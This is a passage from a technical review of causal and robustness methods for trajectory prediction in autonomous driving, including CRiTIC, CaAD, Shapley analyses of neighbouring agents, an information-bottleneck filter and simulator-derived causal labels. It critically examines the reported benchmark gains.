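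PCM's objective also closely resembles that of *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which runs each example through a network twice with different random dropout, adds the two losses and penalises disagreement between the outputs. For tasks with a numerical answer, the penalty is the squared difference, as in PCM. The main difference is that PCM adds noise in only one of the two passes and always to the same half of the map features. R-Drop raised the average BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 32.4 to 34.7 across eight translation tasks, and also improved language understanding. These benchmarks did not test transfer, but they show that an agreement penalty can work without dividing features into stable and changing ones.

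Random masking may also help by increasing the number of cues a network uses, whereas a causal regulariser is meant to reduce it. Zhang and Bottou (2024) observe in *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout* that a network tends to stop learning new features once those it has are enough for the training data. If one of those features fails in a new place, the network has no alternative to use. Very heavy dropout masks most features at random, which forces the network to learn several ways of reaching the same answer.

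Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned existing image networks, pre-trained on a large dataset, with about 90 per cent of the final features masked. Average accuracy on unseen types of image rose from 72.0 to 74.0 per cent for one network and from 70.5 to 71.4 per cent for another. They chose the settings using only data from the training environments, which avoids the problem with PCM's tuning. The method requires a pre-trained network because training a large one from scratch with so much dropout is practically impossible. A predictor like PCM would need either pre-training or a lower dropout rate.

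Jost and colleagues describe CaDeT as drawing on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only the information a prediction needs. Noise can limit information even if it falls on the wrong features, so a gain in accuracy or stability does not show that CaDeT has found the causes of a driver's behaviour.

A suitable experiment would train the same predictor in several ways: normally, with dropout, with noise on all features, with noise and an agreement penalty on a random half of the features redrawn at each step, and with the learned or fixed division. Each version would need equal tuning, with settings chosen on the training cities, and tests in both familiar and unfamiliar cities. If the learned division beat the random half only in unfamiliar cities, that would be evidence that it separates stable cues from unstable ones. If they did equally well, developers could use the random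 version and drop the causal labels.

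## Limiting attention to causally relevant neighbours

CaDeT gives less weight to neighbours it treats as irrelevant but never excludes them. Ahmadi and colleagues' stricter predictor, CRiTIC, estimates which agents influence which and, during training, replaces the features of all the others with noise. Because it classifies each agent separately, researchers can compare its results with the human labels for Waymo's scenes.

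### How CRiTIC chooses its links

CRiTIC first encodes each agent's past track separately, then attaches the same short summary of the map to every agent's features. If the encoder mixed two cars' tracks, blocking one of the cars later would not remove its influence.

A second network scores every possible link between agents. Links have a direction, since the target may react to the car ahead without that car reacting to the target. Before scoring, the network adds information from all the other agents to each agent's features, so the same pair of cars can get different scores in different scenes. A strict choice between link and no link would provide no gradient for training, so the model trains with scores between 0 and 1. A threshold turns these into a yes or no only once the model is in use.

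Left to itself, the network could link every agent to every other. A sparsity penalty discourages this by comparing q, the average probability of a link, with a small share p that the researchers choose in advance:

penalty = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With p at 0.1, the penalty is 0.51 if the network keeps half of all possible links, zero if it keeps a tenth and 0.11 if it keeps none. The penalty limits how many links the network keeps but doesn't affect which ones. That depends mainly on the ordinary loss, which rewards the links that improve the forecast most.

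An extra training task also helps to select links. CRiTIC divides each agent's 1.1 seconds of history into three parts and randomly hides some. It then reconstructs a hidden part from the agent's own earlier parts and the linked agents' behaviour up to and including that period.

Finally, the links control attention. For agent i, each attention layer computes

output_i = Σ_j w_ij · e_ij · v_j + α · Σ_j w_ij · (1 − e_ij) · n_j

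where w_ij is the attention weight on agent j, e_ij is the score of the link from j to i, v_j is agent j's features, n_j is random noise and α sets the strength of the noise. Suppose the target's attention is 50 per cent on itself, 30 per cent on the car ahead and 20 per cent on a parked van, with a full link from the car ahead and none from the van. The van then contributes only noise, which makes the forecast worse, so training shifts attention away from it. After training, α is zero and unlinked agents contribute nothing.

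CRiTIC is built on the predictor MTR and applies its gates in MTR's six encoder layers, so information can still pass along a chain of links. If the first car in a queue has a link to the second, and the second has one to the target, the first car's braking can affect the target's forecast without a direct link.

### Why a useful predictor may not be a cause

CRiTIC's links rest on Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Howard and Kunze (2023), in *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, describe it as a comparison of two models. One predicts a quantity y, such as a car's acceleration, from its own past, and the other also uses the past of a second quantity x, such as another car's acceleration:

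y_t = Σ_k a_k · y_{t−k} + error

y_t = Σ_k (a_k · y_{t−k} + b_k · x_{t−k}) + error

A variable x Granger-causes y if a model that predicts y from the past of both is significantly more accurate than one that uses only y's past. In Howard and Kunze's test scenario, one car follows another while a third drives independently. When the leader brakes, the follower must brake too, so the leader's past improves the prediction of the follower's motion. Making the leader brake would also make the follower brake, so Granger causality and causation by intervention agree here.

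The Granger and interventional definitions of a cause differ in the red-light example if the neighbour brakes a moment before the target. The neighbour's past motion then improves the forecast, so it counts as a Granger cause, even though making the neighbour brake would not change what the target does.

*Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) states that the two definitions coincide when the data include every relevant variable and no variable affects another within the same time step. Traffic recordings rarely meet the first condition, since they usually leave out some common causes. CRiTIC's reconstruction task also relaxes the second. The history is divided into parts of about a third of a second, and when the network reconstructs a hidden part, it may use a linked agent's features from the same period. If two cars brake together for an unseen reason, each car's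 features can therefore help the network reconstruct the other's motion, which encourages a link between them.

The main idea CRiTIC takes from Löwe and colleagues is to use one network to infer a separate graph for each scene and another to learn the rules of motion common to all scenes. Older methods fit a new model to each recording. Howard and Kunze tested ten methods that infer causes from observation and found that they struggle on individual traffic scenes. A short scene may contain only one reaction, and drivers' reaction times vary. Learning from thousands of scenes helps make up for the few reactions in each, but it cannot reveal a hidden common cause.

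Another option is to simulate what a driver would have done if a neighbour had acted differently. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) applies three variants of this approach to 3,396 scenes from High-D, a set of highway recordings. This is closer to an intervention, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated drivers are.

### Steadier forecasts, larger errors

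Ahmadi and colleagues ran the deletion test on two versions of CRiTIC. According to their conference poster, they count links from the recording car's perspective, so the percentages below are the share of the car's neighbours that can directly affect its forecast. The last three models trained on a fifth of the data and learned to predict both the recording car and other agents.

| Model | minADE, full scene | minADE after deletion | Per-scene change | As share of original error |
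|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.339 m | 0.360 m | 0.073 m | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC, 20% of links | 0.362 m | 0.380 m | 0.058 m | 16.0% |
| CRiTIC, 4% of links | 0.389 m | 0.399 m | 0.039 m | 9.9% |
| MTR, more targets | 0.384 m | 0.407 m | 0.075 m | 19.5% |
| CRiTIC, more targets, 20% of links | 0.395 m | 0.413 m | 0.061 m | 15.4% |
| CRiTIC, more targets, 4% of links | 0.426 m | 0.441 m | 0.040 m | 9.4% |

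The paper's headline figure, a 54 per cent improvement in robustness, is the fall from 21.5 to 9.9 per cent. Part of that fall comes from dividing by a larger original error; in metres, the per-scene change fell by 47 per cent.

CRiTIC's forecasts change less when irrelevant agents are deleted, but MTR's are more accurate even after the deletion. On scenes without irrelevant agents, MTR's error is 0.360 metres, compared with 0.380 and 0.399 for the two versions of CRiTIC. MTR is also more accurate when the models have more targets. By this measure, a planner would do better with MTR whether or not the irrelevant agents were present.

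The loss of accuracy does not appear in every test. On Waymo's standard validation task, CRiTIC is slightly better than MTR on both minADE (0.598 against 0.605 metres) and mean average precision (0.419 against 0.416). Ahmadi and colleagues do not say what share of links the version of CRiTIC tested keeps, so these results do not show that a very sparse graph preserves accuracy.

A share of 4 per cent is probably too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that 13 per cent of agents are causal on average, so this version must cut off at least roughly two-thirds of the causal agents, even if every link it keeps is correct. Some of those agents may not matter yet, because the labellers watched a 20-second segment and the model receives little more than a second of it. But Ahmadi and colleagues do not report what happens when the *causal* agents are removed, which would show whether the model still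 responds to them. They recommend setting the share through a safety analysis, because a model with no links would pass the deletion test perfectly.

They also found that CRiTIC remained more robust than the other models when they opened all the gates after training, letting every neighbour contribute. Their explanation is that the attention layers had already learned during training to favour linked agents. However, noise can reduce overfitting wherever it is added, as the comparison with dropout suggested for CaDeT and PCM. Training a version in which noise replaces randomly chosen neighbours would help to separate the two explanations.

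### Agreement with people

CRiTIC never trains on the human labels, so they provide an independent check on its links. Precision is the share of linked agents that people marked as causal, and recall is the share of marked agents that have a link. A lower threshold adds links, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a perfect ranking of agents scores 1. The table shows this score and the effect of removing parts of the model.

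| Version | minADE | Mean average precision | Relative change after deletion | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No link network | 0.385 m | 0.824 | 23.6% | – |
| Link network | 0.391 m | 0.818 | 15.7% | 0.348 |
| Link network and reconstruction | 0.395 m | 0.818 | 15.4% | 0.373 |

This ablation is better evidence than CaDeT's, which measured only accuracy. The link network accounts for nearly all the gain in robustness and slightly reduces accuracy. However, the model without the link network is less robust than MTR in the same setting, so the full model's gain over MTR is 4.1 percentage points, half the 8.2-point gain in the ablation.

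The reconstruction task brought the choice of links closer to the human labels, but it hardly affected robustness and made the forecasts slightly less accurate.

The final agreement score of 0.373 is far from perfect, but a random ranking would score only about 0.13, the share of agents that people marked. Ranking neighbours by distance would be a more demanding comparison, since causal agents tend to be closer to the recording car. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report a score for this, so the network may have learned little more than that nearby agents matter.

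Some disagreement is also expected, because people judged what would influence a driver, whereas CRiTIC looks for agents that improve a forecast, including any that only show that a light is red.

### The 29 per cent gain

Ahmadi and colleagues also report up to 29 per cent better performance in unfamiliar places. They tested this on the INTERACTION dataset, using CILF's split of three training sites and eight unseen ones. The models predicted three seconds of motion from one second of history.

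| Model | ADE, unseen | ADE, seen | ADE gap | FDE, unseen | FDE, seen | FDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.07 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| CRiTIC | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The generalisation gap for ADE fell by 29 per cent, from 0.28 to 0.20 metres. ADE at the unseen sites fell by only 7 per cent, and FDE there did not change.

The gap in error between seen and unseen sites can shrink because a model improves at the unseen sites or because it gets worse at the seen ones. Of the 0.08-metre reduction in the ADE gap, 0.03 metres came from a smaller error at the unseen sites and 0.05 from a larger error at the seen ones. The whole reduction in the FDE gap came from the seen sites, where the error rose by half. A model with an ADE of 0.42 metres everywhere would have no gap, but it would do no better than MTR at the unseen sites and would have three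 times MTR's error at the seen ones.

The gap can also grow when a model improves, as it did for most predictors in CMVTP's intersection test. The gap helped locate the improvement there, but it does not show which model to use.

The same problem arises in image classification. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) warns that a classifier can close the gap while becoming less accurate on both kinds of data, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) recommends reporting performance on both. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) defines two more informative measures. Relative robustness is how much a method improves accuracy on unfamiliar data. Effective robustness is how much more accurate a model is on unfamiliar data than would be expected of ordinary models that do equally well on familiar data. A useful method should have both.

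Compared with MTR, CRiTIC's relative robustness is 0.03 metres for ADE and zero for FDE. Its effective robustness may be larger. Models that do worse on familiar data usually do worse on unfamiliar data, so an ordinary predictor with CRiTIC's seen error of 0.19 metres would probably have an unseen error above MTR's 0.42 metres, whereas CRiTIC's is 0.39. This is the best argument for CRiTIC in these results, but measuring the effect would require several ordinary predictors, and MTR is the only comparable one. The other models in the paper's table have errors of about two metres at unseen sites, but those figures come from Li and colleagues, whose models forecast five seconds ahead instead of three.

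Even if CRiTIC's advantage is real, the causal links may not be responsible for it. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant agents cause part of the difference between sites, and that CRiTIC is less affected because it relies on them less, but they describe this as speculation. CRiTIC also differs from MTR in how it processes the map, and they did not repeat the INTERACTION test without the link network. They also do not report how much the results vary between training runs, and a difference of three centimetres could fall within that variation.

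### Relevant agents in an end-to-end planner

*Causality-Aware End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Ego-Centric Joint Scene Modeling* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies relevant neighbours by geometry instead of predictive value. Its system, CaAD, plans a self-driving car's path from sensor data. During training, it predicts several paths for each neighbour and counts the neighbour as relevant if any of them would collide with the path the car actually took. The check uses the shape of the car's path but ignores its timing, so a cyclist the car waited for can still count as relevant because their paths intersect, even though the two were never in the same place at once.

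CaAD then learns combinations of futures, such as one in which the car merges and a neighbour yields, or one in which the car waits and the neighbour goes first. Training selects the combination closest to the car's real path and corrects the relevant neighbours' forecasts within it. For each of the other neighbours, training corrects whichever of that neighbour's own predicted paths is best. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward the planner for making progress without collisions.

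The collision rule would usually leave out a car that brakes for the same red light in the next lane, because the two paths do not cross. In this respect it is better than Granger causality. But CaAD uses the rule only to organise training, so the planner can still attend to the other neighbours and rely on them. Moon and colleagues use "causal" to mean that the car's plan and its neighbours' reactions depend on each other. They do not adjust for confounders or penalise reliance on irrelevant agents.

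CaAD successfully completed 71.8 per cent of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a simulated test. HiP-AD, the planner it extends, completed 69.1 per cent, or six fewer routes. On a subset of 54 routes, with shorter training, HiP-AD succeeded on 34. Learning combined futures raised this to 41, and reinforcement learning to 43. CaAD scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, where the best earlier result in the comparison was 90.8.

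Moon and colleagues did not test CaAD under a deliberate distribution shift, such as a held-out city, or on scenes with irrelevant agents deleted. They leave transfer to more varied real-world settings to future work. They also warn that performance can fall when the system misses an important agent or encounters local conventions that are rare in its training data. They did not observe it reliably making way for approaching emergency vehicles.

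## Which neighbours help, and whether filtering them works

CRiTIC and CaAD both use a rule to decide which neighbours matter, but neither measures whether a given neighbour makes the forecast better or worse. Jost and colleagues measured this for five recent predictors. They found that many neighbours make forecasts worse, and that the harmful ones vary between networks that differ only in their random seed. They also tried to filter out the unhelpful information using a penalty called the conditional information bottleneck, but the results were mixed.

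### Scoring each neighbour

Each neighbour in a scene gets a Shapley value, which Makansi and colleagues had used to compare neighbours with the target's own past. Here it measures the neighbour's effect on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the path the target actually took, so a negative value means the neighbour helps. An exact calculation for 20 neighbours would need forecasts for more than a million subsets, so the researchers averaged over a random sample of the orders in which neighbours can be added.

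Helpful neighbours have been called "Super Agents" and harmful ones "Confounding Agents". The second name is misleading, because a harmful neighbour isn't necessarily a confounder in the causal sense.

The insertion test starts with no neighbours and adds them in order of score, the most helpful first. The error falls, then rises as the harmful ones are added. The table gives minADE in metres with no neighbours, with all of them, and at the lowest point in between, averaged over five training runs (three for BeTop). The nuScenes figures use the best of ten predicted paths.

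| Model | Dataset | No neighbours | Helpful ones only | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | nuScenes | 1.116 | 0.961 | 1.053 |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 1.024 | 0.882 | 0.948 |
| MTR | Waymo | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.700 |
| EDA | Waymo | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.673 |
| BeTop | Waymo, interacting pairs | 1.221 | 0.912 | 0.988 |

For QEANet, the helpful neighbours reduce the prediction error by 0.155 metres, but the harmful ones add back 0.092 metres, about three-fifths of the gain. For MTR, the helpful neighbours reduce the error by 0.198 metres and the harmful ones add back only 0.005 metres.

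Overfitting may explain the difference, since nuScenes is the much smaller dataset. This fits with QEANet's harmful neighbours doing far more damage on validation scenes than on training scenes. But BeTop still lost a quarter of its gain, even though it trained on all of Waymo's data and MTR and EDA trained on only a fifth of it. BeTop comes from *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2024) and uses braid theory to describe how road users' paths weave around one another. Its task also differs from that of the other models, because it forecasts two interacting vehicles jointly.

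The choice of scenes may also partly explain the small harm for MTR and EDA. To save computing time, Jost and colleagues scored these two models only in scenes with at most 24 agents. This excluded the most crowded scenes, which probably have the most irrelevant neighbours.

The table may also overstate how much neighbours contribute. The models had learned to forecast with neighbours present, so an empty street is an unusual input for them. A network trained without neighbours from the start might do better than these models do when neighbours are removed.

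*Poly-Autoregressive Prediction for Modeling Interactions* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing networks built for different numbers of agents. On nuScenes, a version with ten agents did about as well as one with three. The paper's suggested explanation is that only two neighbours matter much to a driver, the car directly ahead and one in the adjacent lane. That agrees with the finding that few neighbours help, but the seven extra agents did not noticeably worsen the predictions.

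### Choosing with hindsight

The researchers identified the helpful neighbours by comparing forecasts with the path the target later took. A self-driving car cannot do this, and the procedure would show an apparent gain even if the neighbours contained no useful information. Suppose a scene has ten neighbours, each equally likely to raise or lower the error by one centimetre. Their effects cancel out on average, but keeping only those that happened to lower the error would leave about five and improve the forecast by about five centimetres.

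Statisticians call this double dipping, using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s. Jost and colleagues state that their selection requires the true path. They select by NLL and also report distances, but this removes little of the bias because both measures compare the forecast with the same path.

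An experiment on pedestrians suggests how much hindsight can improve forecasts. Urano, Taketsugu and Ukita (2025), in *Selective Social-Interaction via Individual Importance for Fast Human Trajectory Prediction*, hid one neighbour at a time from a predictor and kept the most accurate forecast for each scene. This reduced ADE from 0.376 to 0.314. They also trained a network to choose the relevant people from past movement alone, but ADE was then 0.377. The network reduced computation by about 8 per cent but achieved none of the gain in accuracy. A better selector might achieve some of it, since Urano and colleagues suspect that one of their training losses, which forces the importance scores apart, conflicts with accuracy.

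Jost and colleagues could have reduced the bias by using one trained copy of QEANet to choose the helpful neighbours and another to test that choice. Their results on training runs suggest that little of the gain would have remained.

### Five training runs that disagree

Training a neural network involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the examples. A random seed fixes these choices, so changing the seed gives a different network from the same design and data. Jost and colleagues trained QEANet with five seeds and calculated, for each neighbour i, the share of the N = 5 networks that it helped:

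r_i = (1/N) Σ_j 1[φ_ij < 0]

Here φ_ij is the neighbour's Shapley value in network j, and the bracket is 1 when that value is negative. A share of 0 or 1 means all five networks agree. If a separate coin toss decided the sign in each network, all five would agree on one neighbour in 16 and split three to two on 10 in 16.

The actual shares closely followed the random baseline. Yet the five networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation in minADE of 0.010 metres, so they would look interchangeable on an ordinary benchmark.

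Noise in the scores is an unlikely explanation, because most neighbours stayed consistently helpful or consistently harmful when the researchers ran a single trained network five times with different random draws. This check matters because Shapley estimates can be unstable even for a fixed model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan, where two explanations of the same decision by the same model shared none of their top three factors. In that paper's experiments on tabular data, retraining the model generally caused more of the disagreement on small datasets, and sampling noise caused more on large ones. For QEANet, retraining appears to be the main cause, although Jost and colleagues do not say whether they also drew new orders of neighbours for each repetition.

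The measure of agreement records whether a neighbour helps or harms the forecast, but not by how much. A distant parked car that barely affects the forecast may count as helpful in one network and harmful in another. If most neighbours have negligible effects, five networks could agree about the car directly ahead and still show only chance-level agreement overall. Weighting each neighbour by the size of its effect would show how much of the disagreement matters to a planner.

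Similar disagreement occurs well outside driving. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports that, in fields from medical imaging to language, networks that differ only in their random seed can score equally on ordinary tests but behave differently on stress tests. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves that two models can label every input identically yet respond in arbitrarily different ways to small changes in almost all of those inputs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the data or the pattern of dropout. Feature importance often differed between networks with similar accuracy, and on tabular data the starting weights usually caused the most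 disagreement.

Apicella and colleagues also warn that different importance scores do not prove that two networks work by different causal mechanisms. The QEANet results therefore show that the influence of individual neighbours is unstable, but not whether the networks respond to the wrong neighbours. To examine this, Jost and colleagues used the human labels from the CausalAgents benchmark.

The researchers scored the neighbours for five training runs of MTR. Agents that people had marked as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. For non-causal agents, the results followed the random baseline. They conclude that the model does not prioritise the agents that matter.

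Their deletion test complicates that conclusion. Deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error by 61.7 per cent, while deleting the far more numerous non-causal agents changed it by 12.7 per cent. MTR evidently responds much more strongly to the causal agents, but the Shapley values suggest that it often responds to them wrongly, for example by forecasting that the target will brake for a merging car when it actually speeds up.

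This instability is also a problem for methods that claim to identify causal neighbours. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report whether CRiTIC chooses the same links after retraining with a different seed. If the links differed, at most one of the resulting graphs could be correct.

### Putting a price on information

To make the models more selective, Jost and colleagues used a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in *The information bottleneck method*. A network compresses an input X into a summary T, which should help to predict the outcome Y while containing as little else about X as possible:

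minimise −I(Y; T) + β · I(X; T)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards a summary for being informative about the outcome. The second penalises it, with weight β, for the information it keeps about the input.

Lee, Hyun and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Graph Information Bottleneck for Molecular Relational Learning*, extended this to inputs whose relevance depends on a context. In one of their chemical examples, a certain group of atoms makes a molecule less soluble in water but may not matter when the solvent is oil. A summary of the molecule should therefore keep different details depending on the solvent. The conditional version is

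minimise −I(Y; T₁ | X₂) + β · I(X₁; T₁ | X₂)

For motion prediction, X₁ is the information about the neighbours, T₁ is its compressed summary, X₂ is the target's past and Y is its future path. The vertical bar means "given", so both terms measure only information that the target's past does not already provide. A car in the next lane may be worth including when the target is drifting towards it, but not when the target is holding its lane.

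In an invented example, the target is equally likely to stop or drive on, and its past doesn't indicate which. The car ahead brakes half the time, and whether it brakes matches whether the target stops in 89 per cent of cases. Recording whether that car brakes takes one bit and removes half a bit of uncertainty about the target, so that bit is worth keeping if β, the penalty per bit recorded, is below 0.5. Recording the exact position of a parked van also takes bits but reveals nothing about the target's future, so the summary should omit it for any positive β.

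Mutual information is generally hard to compute for a neural network. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) made the original principle practical by deriving a bound that a network can optimise during training. Lee and colleagues limited the information in the summary by adding random noise to the features, so that it keeps only what is worth protecting from the noise. Jost and colleagues placed their filter, which needs no human labels, between the part of each predictor that encodes the neighbours and the part that combines them with the lanes.

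The bottleneck could make a model less likely to use neighbours in place of the map, as in the example of the bend, because it penalises information about neighbours but not about lanes. Jost and colleagues did not test this.

However, the formula has no term for causes or for differences between places. The filter would therefore probably let through the neighbour's braking in the red-light example, and any other cue that works in every training scene but fails in a new city.

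### Gains in three models, losses in two

The table gives minADE in metres, and its standard deviation across training runs, for the five predictors with and without the bottleneck. The figures for MTR and EDA include the crowded scenes, so they differ from those above.

| Model | Without bottleneck | With bottleneck | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.053 ± 0.010 | 1.042 ± 0.016 | −1.0% |
| LAformer | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.985 ± 0.006 | +3.9% |
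| MTR | 0.673 ± 0.003 | 0.664 ± 0.003 | −1.3% |
| EDA | 0.654 ± 0.004 | 0.640 ± 0.006 | −2.1% |
| BeTop | 0.988 ± 0.002 | 1.018 ± 0.023 | +3.0% |

The gains for MTR and EDA are small but larger than the variation between runs, and both models also improved on final error and miss rate. QEANet's gain is within that variation. The two losses are larger than any of the gains. BeTop got worse on all three measures, and Jost and colleagues do not explain why. They searched for the best β over four orders of magnitude but do not state which data they used to choose it.

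They suggest that LAformer benefits less because it focuses on selecting lane segments and makes less use of neighbours. Its results are hard to interpret in any case, because the retrained model was much weaker than the published one. Its minADE over the best of five paths was 1.604 metres without the bottleneck, whereas *GC-GAT* (2025) lists LAformer at 1.19 on the public nuScenes leaderboard. The leaderboard uses a separate test set, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

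QEANet's small gain does not seem to come from better use of neighbours. Its error was lower with the bottleneck, by 0.011 metres when all neighbours were present and by 0.007 metres when none were. Jost and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter makes the model more robust in general. They also point out that the gap in error between using all neighbours and using only the helpful ones narrowed from 0.092 to 0.065 metres. But more than half of that narrowing came from the error with only the helpful neighbours rising from 0.961 to 0.977 metres.

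For MTR the corresponding gap fell from an already tiny 0.005 metres to zero. The benefit from neighbours rose slightly for EDA, from 0.168 to 0.171 metres, but fell for MTR, from 0.193 to 0.172 metres, although the researchers write that it rose for both Waymo models.

In LAformer, the bottleneck seems to have suppressed useful information along with the rest. Including neighbours reduced minADE by 0.076 metres without the bottleneck, but by only 0.047 metres with it. On NLL, the measure used to decide which neighbours were helpful, the model with the bottleneck did better with no neighbours (34.0) than with all of them (35.7).

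### Less sensitive to every neighbour

Jost and colleagues repeated the deletion test on the two Waymo models. The table gives the average change per scene as a share of the original error.

| Model | Causal agents deleted | Non-causal agents deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 61.7% ± 6.3 | 12.7% ± 1.7 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 58.1% ± 1.0 | 11.6% ± 0.3 |
| EDA | 72.7% ± 1.5 | 17.0% ± 0.4 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 65.6% ± 4.7 | 14.8% ± 0.7 |

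With filtering, both models mostly learned to rely less on neighbours in general. Sensitivity to irrelevant (non-causal) agents fell by 9 per cent in MTR and 13 per cent in EDA, although the MTR drop is smaller than the variation between runs of the original model. A filter that recognised irrelevant neighbours would leave sensitivity to causal agents roughly unchanged, but that also fell, by 6 per cent in MTR and 10 per cent in EDA. Before filtering, deleting the causal agents changed MTR's error 4.9 times as much as deleting the others, and afterwards 5.0 times. For EDA the ratio went from 4.3 to 4.4.

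The researchers also added random noise to the recorded tracks and ran the two nuScenes models again. At the higher of two noise levels, the bottleneck reduced the change in QEANet's error from 1.48 to 1.33 per cent, and in LAformer's from 2.06 to 0.71 per cent. However, LAformer also lost the most accuracy, and part of its stability may come from making less use of the neighbours' tracks. None of the experiments included plain dropout on the neighbour features as a control, or a city that the models had not seen.

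The filter looks somewhat better when judged by Shapley values. Causal agents that helped all five runs of MTR lowered NLL by about 3 on average with the filter, compared with about 0.5 without it. Non-causal agents that harmed all five raised NLL by less than 3.5 on average, down from more than 4. But the share of causal agents that helped did not rise, and the five runs disagreed about as much as before. Jost and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck makes predictors more robust in general but no better at telling causal agents from non-causal ones.

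The researchers had hoped that a model's own Shapley values might serve as training labels for relevance, but the helpful neighbours hardly match the causal ones, and the values change with the seed. Such labels would therefore have to come from outside the model.

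## Training with known causes from a simulator

A simulator is one outside source of such labels, because researchers can remove one agent, rerun the scene from the same start and measure how far the target's path moves. On a real street, nobody can observe what a driver would have done without the car ahead. Rahimi and colleagues ran this test on simulated pedestrians and used the results to train predictors.

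### Direct, indirect and non-causal agents

The effect of neighbour i is the average distance, over T time steps, between the target's path with everyone present, y, and its path without that neighbour, y⁽ⁱ⁾:

E_i = (1/T) Σ_t ‖y_t − y_t⁽ⁱ⁾‖

The pedestrians follow ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), a rule under which each person heads for a goal and shares the work of avoiding collisions. Rahimi and colleagues modified it so that pedestrians react only to people nearby and within a 210-degree field of view. The simulator therefore shows who could see whom at each step.

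A neighbour is non-causal if its effect is below 0.02 in the simulator's units of length, and causal if its effect is above 0.1. A causal neighbour is direct if the target can see it in at least one time step, and indirect otherwise. The average training scene has 8.4 direct, 0.5 indirect and 1.3 non-causal neighbours, plus a few between the thresholds.

Suppose three cars drive in a queue with the target last. The first car drives at 8 metres per second, and the other two would drive at 10 on a clear road. The target's driver sees only the middle car, so the first car affects the target indirectly, by slowing the middle car. Without the first car, the target would be 2 metres further on after one second and 10 metres further on after five. The first car's effect, measured once a second and averaged over the five seconds, is 6 metres.

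### The challenge to CausalAgents

Rahimi and colleagues object that CausalAgents leaves out indirect influence, as in this queue, and deletes agents in groups. In their simulations, removing two or more non-causal neighbours together often changed the target's path, although removing any one of them alone had almost no effect.

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) gives an example of how this can happen. A car waits to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing either approaching car doesn't change what the waiting car does, because the other still blocks the turn, but removing both lets it go.

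The objection to group deletion applies more to labels made by deleting agents than to CausalAgents. The human labellers for CausalAgents marked any agent that would influence a driver, so they would presumably have marked both approaching cars.

Rahimi and colleagues trained five existing predictors on the simulated scenes and then tested them. They deleted one neighbour at a time and compared the change in the forecast with the true effect. If deleting a neighbour moves the true path by 0.8 and the forecast by 0.3, the causal error is 0.5.

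| Model | ADE | Causal error, non-causal agents | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBot | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

The errors for causal neighbours are about 7 to 24 times those for non-causal ones. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that recent models are already partly robust to irrelevant agents, and that their main weakness is underestimating the effect of relevant ones.

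The comparison may overstate the models' robustness. A non-causal neighbour's true effect is almost zero, so a model that ignored everyone would do very well in that column and badly in the next two. Most agents in these simulations are also causal, whereas most in Waymo's data are non-causal. The results do not contradict those of Roelofs and colleagues, because small reactions to single agents could still add up when dozens disappear at once.

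The evidence that models underestimate real influences is stronger. When Rahimi and colleagues plotted AutoBot's estimated effects against the true ones, the estimates were often too low, especially for indirect causes. However, the average error is only 4 to 19 per cent higher for indirect causes than for direct ones. AutoBot has the lowest forecasting error but the highest causal errors, so forecasting accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has learned who influences whom.

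### Two penalties on the encoder

CaDeT and CRiTIC have to work out which agents matter while learning to forecast. Rahimi and colleagues instead give the network the simulator's answer, through a penalty on its internal representation. An encoder and a small extra network turn each scene into a vector. With p as the vector for the full scene and p_i as the vector without neighbour i, the distance between them is

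d_i = 1 − (p · p_i) / (‖p‖ · ‖p_i‖)

This is zero when the vectors point in the same direction. The aim is for the representation to change more when a more influential neighbour disappears, so that d_i < d_j whenever E_i < E_j.

The contrastive penalty needs only yes-or-no labels. It compares the distance for one causal neighbour, d⁺, with the distances d_k for non-causal neighbours:

L_contrast = −log [ exp(d⁺/τ) / (exp(d⁺/τ) + Σ_k exp(d_k/τ)) ]

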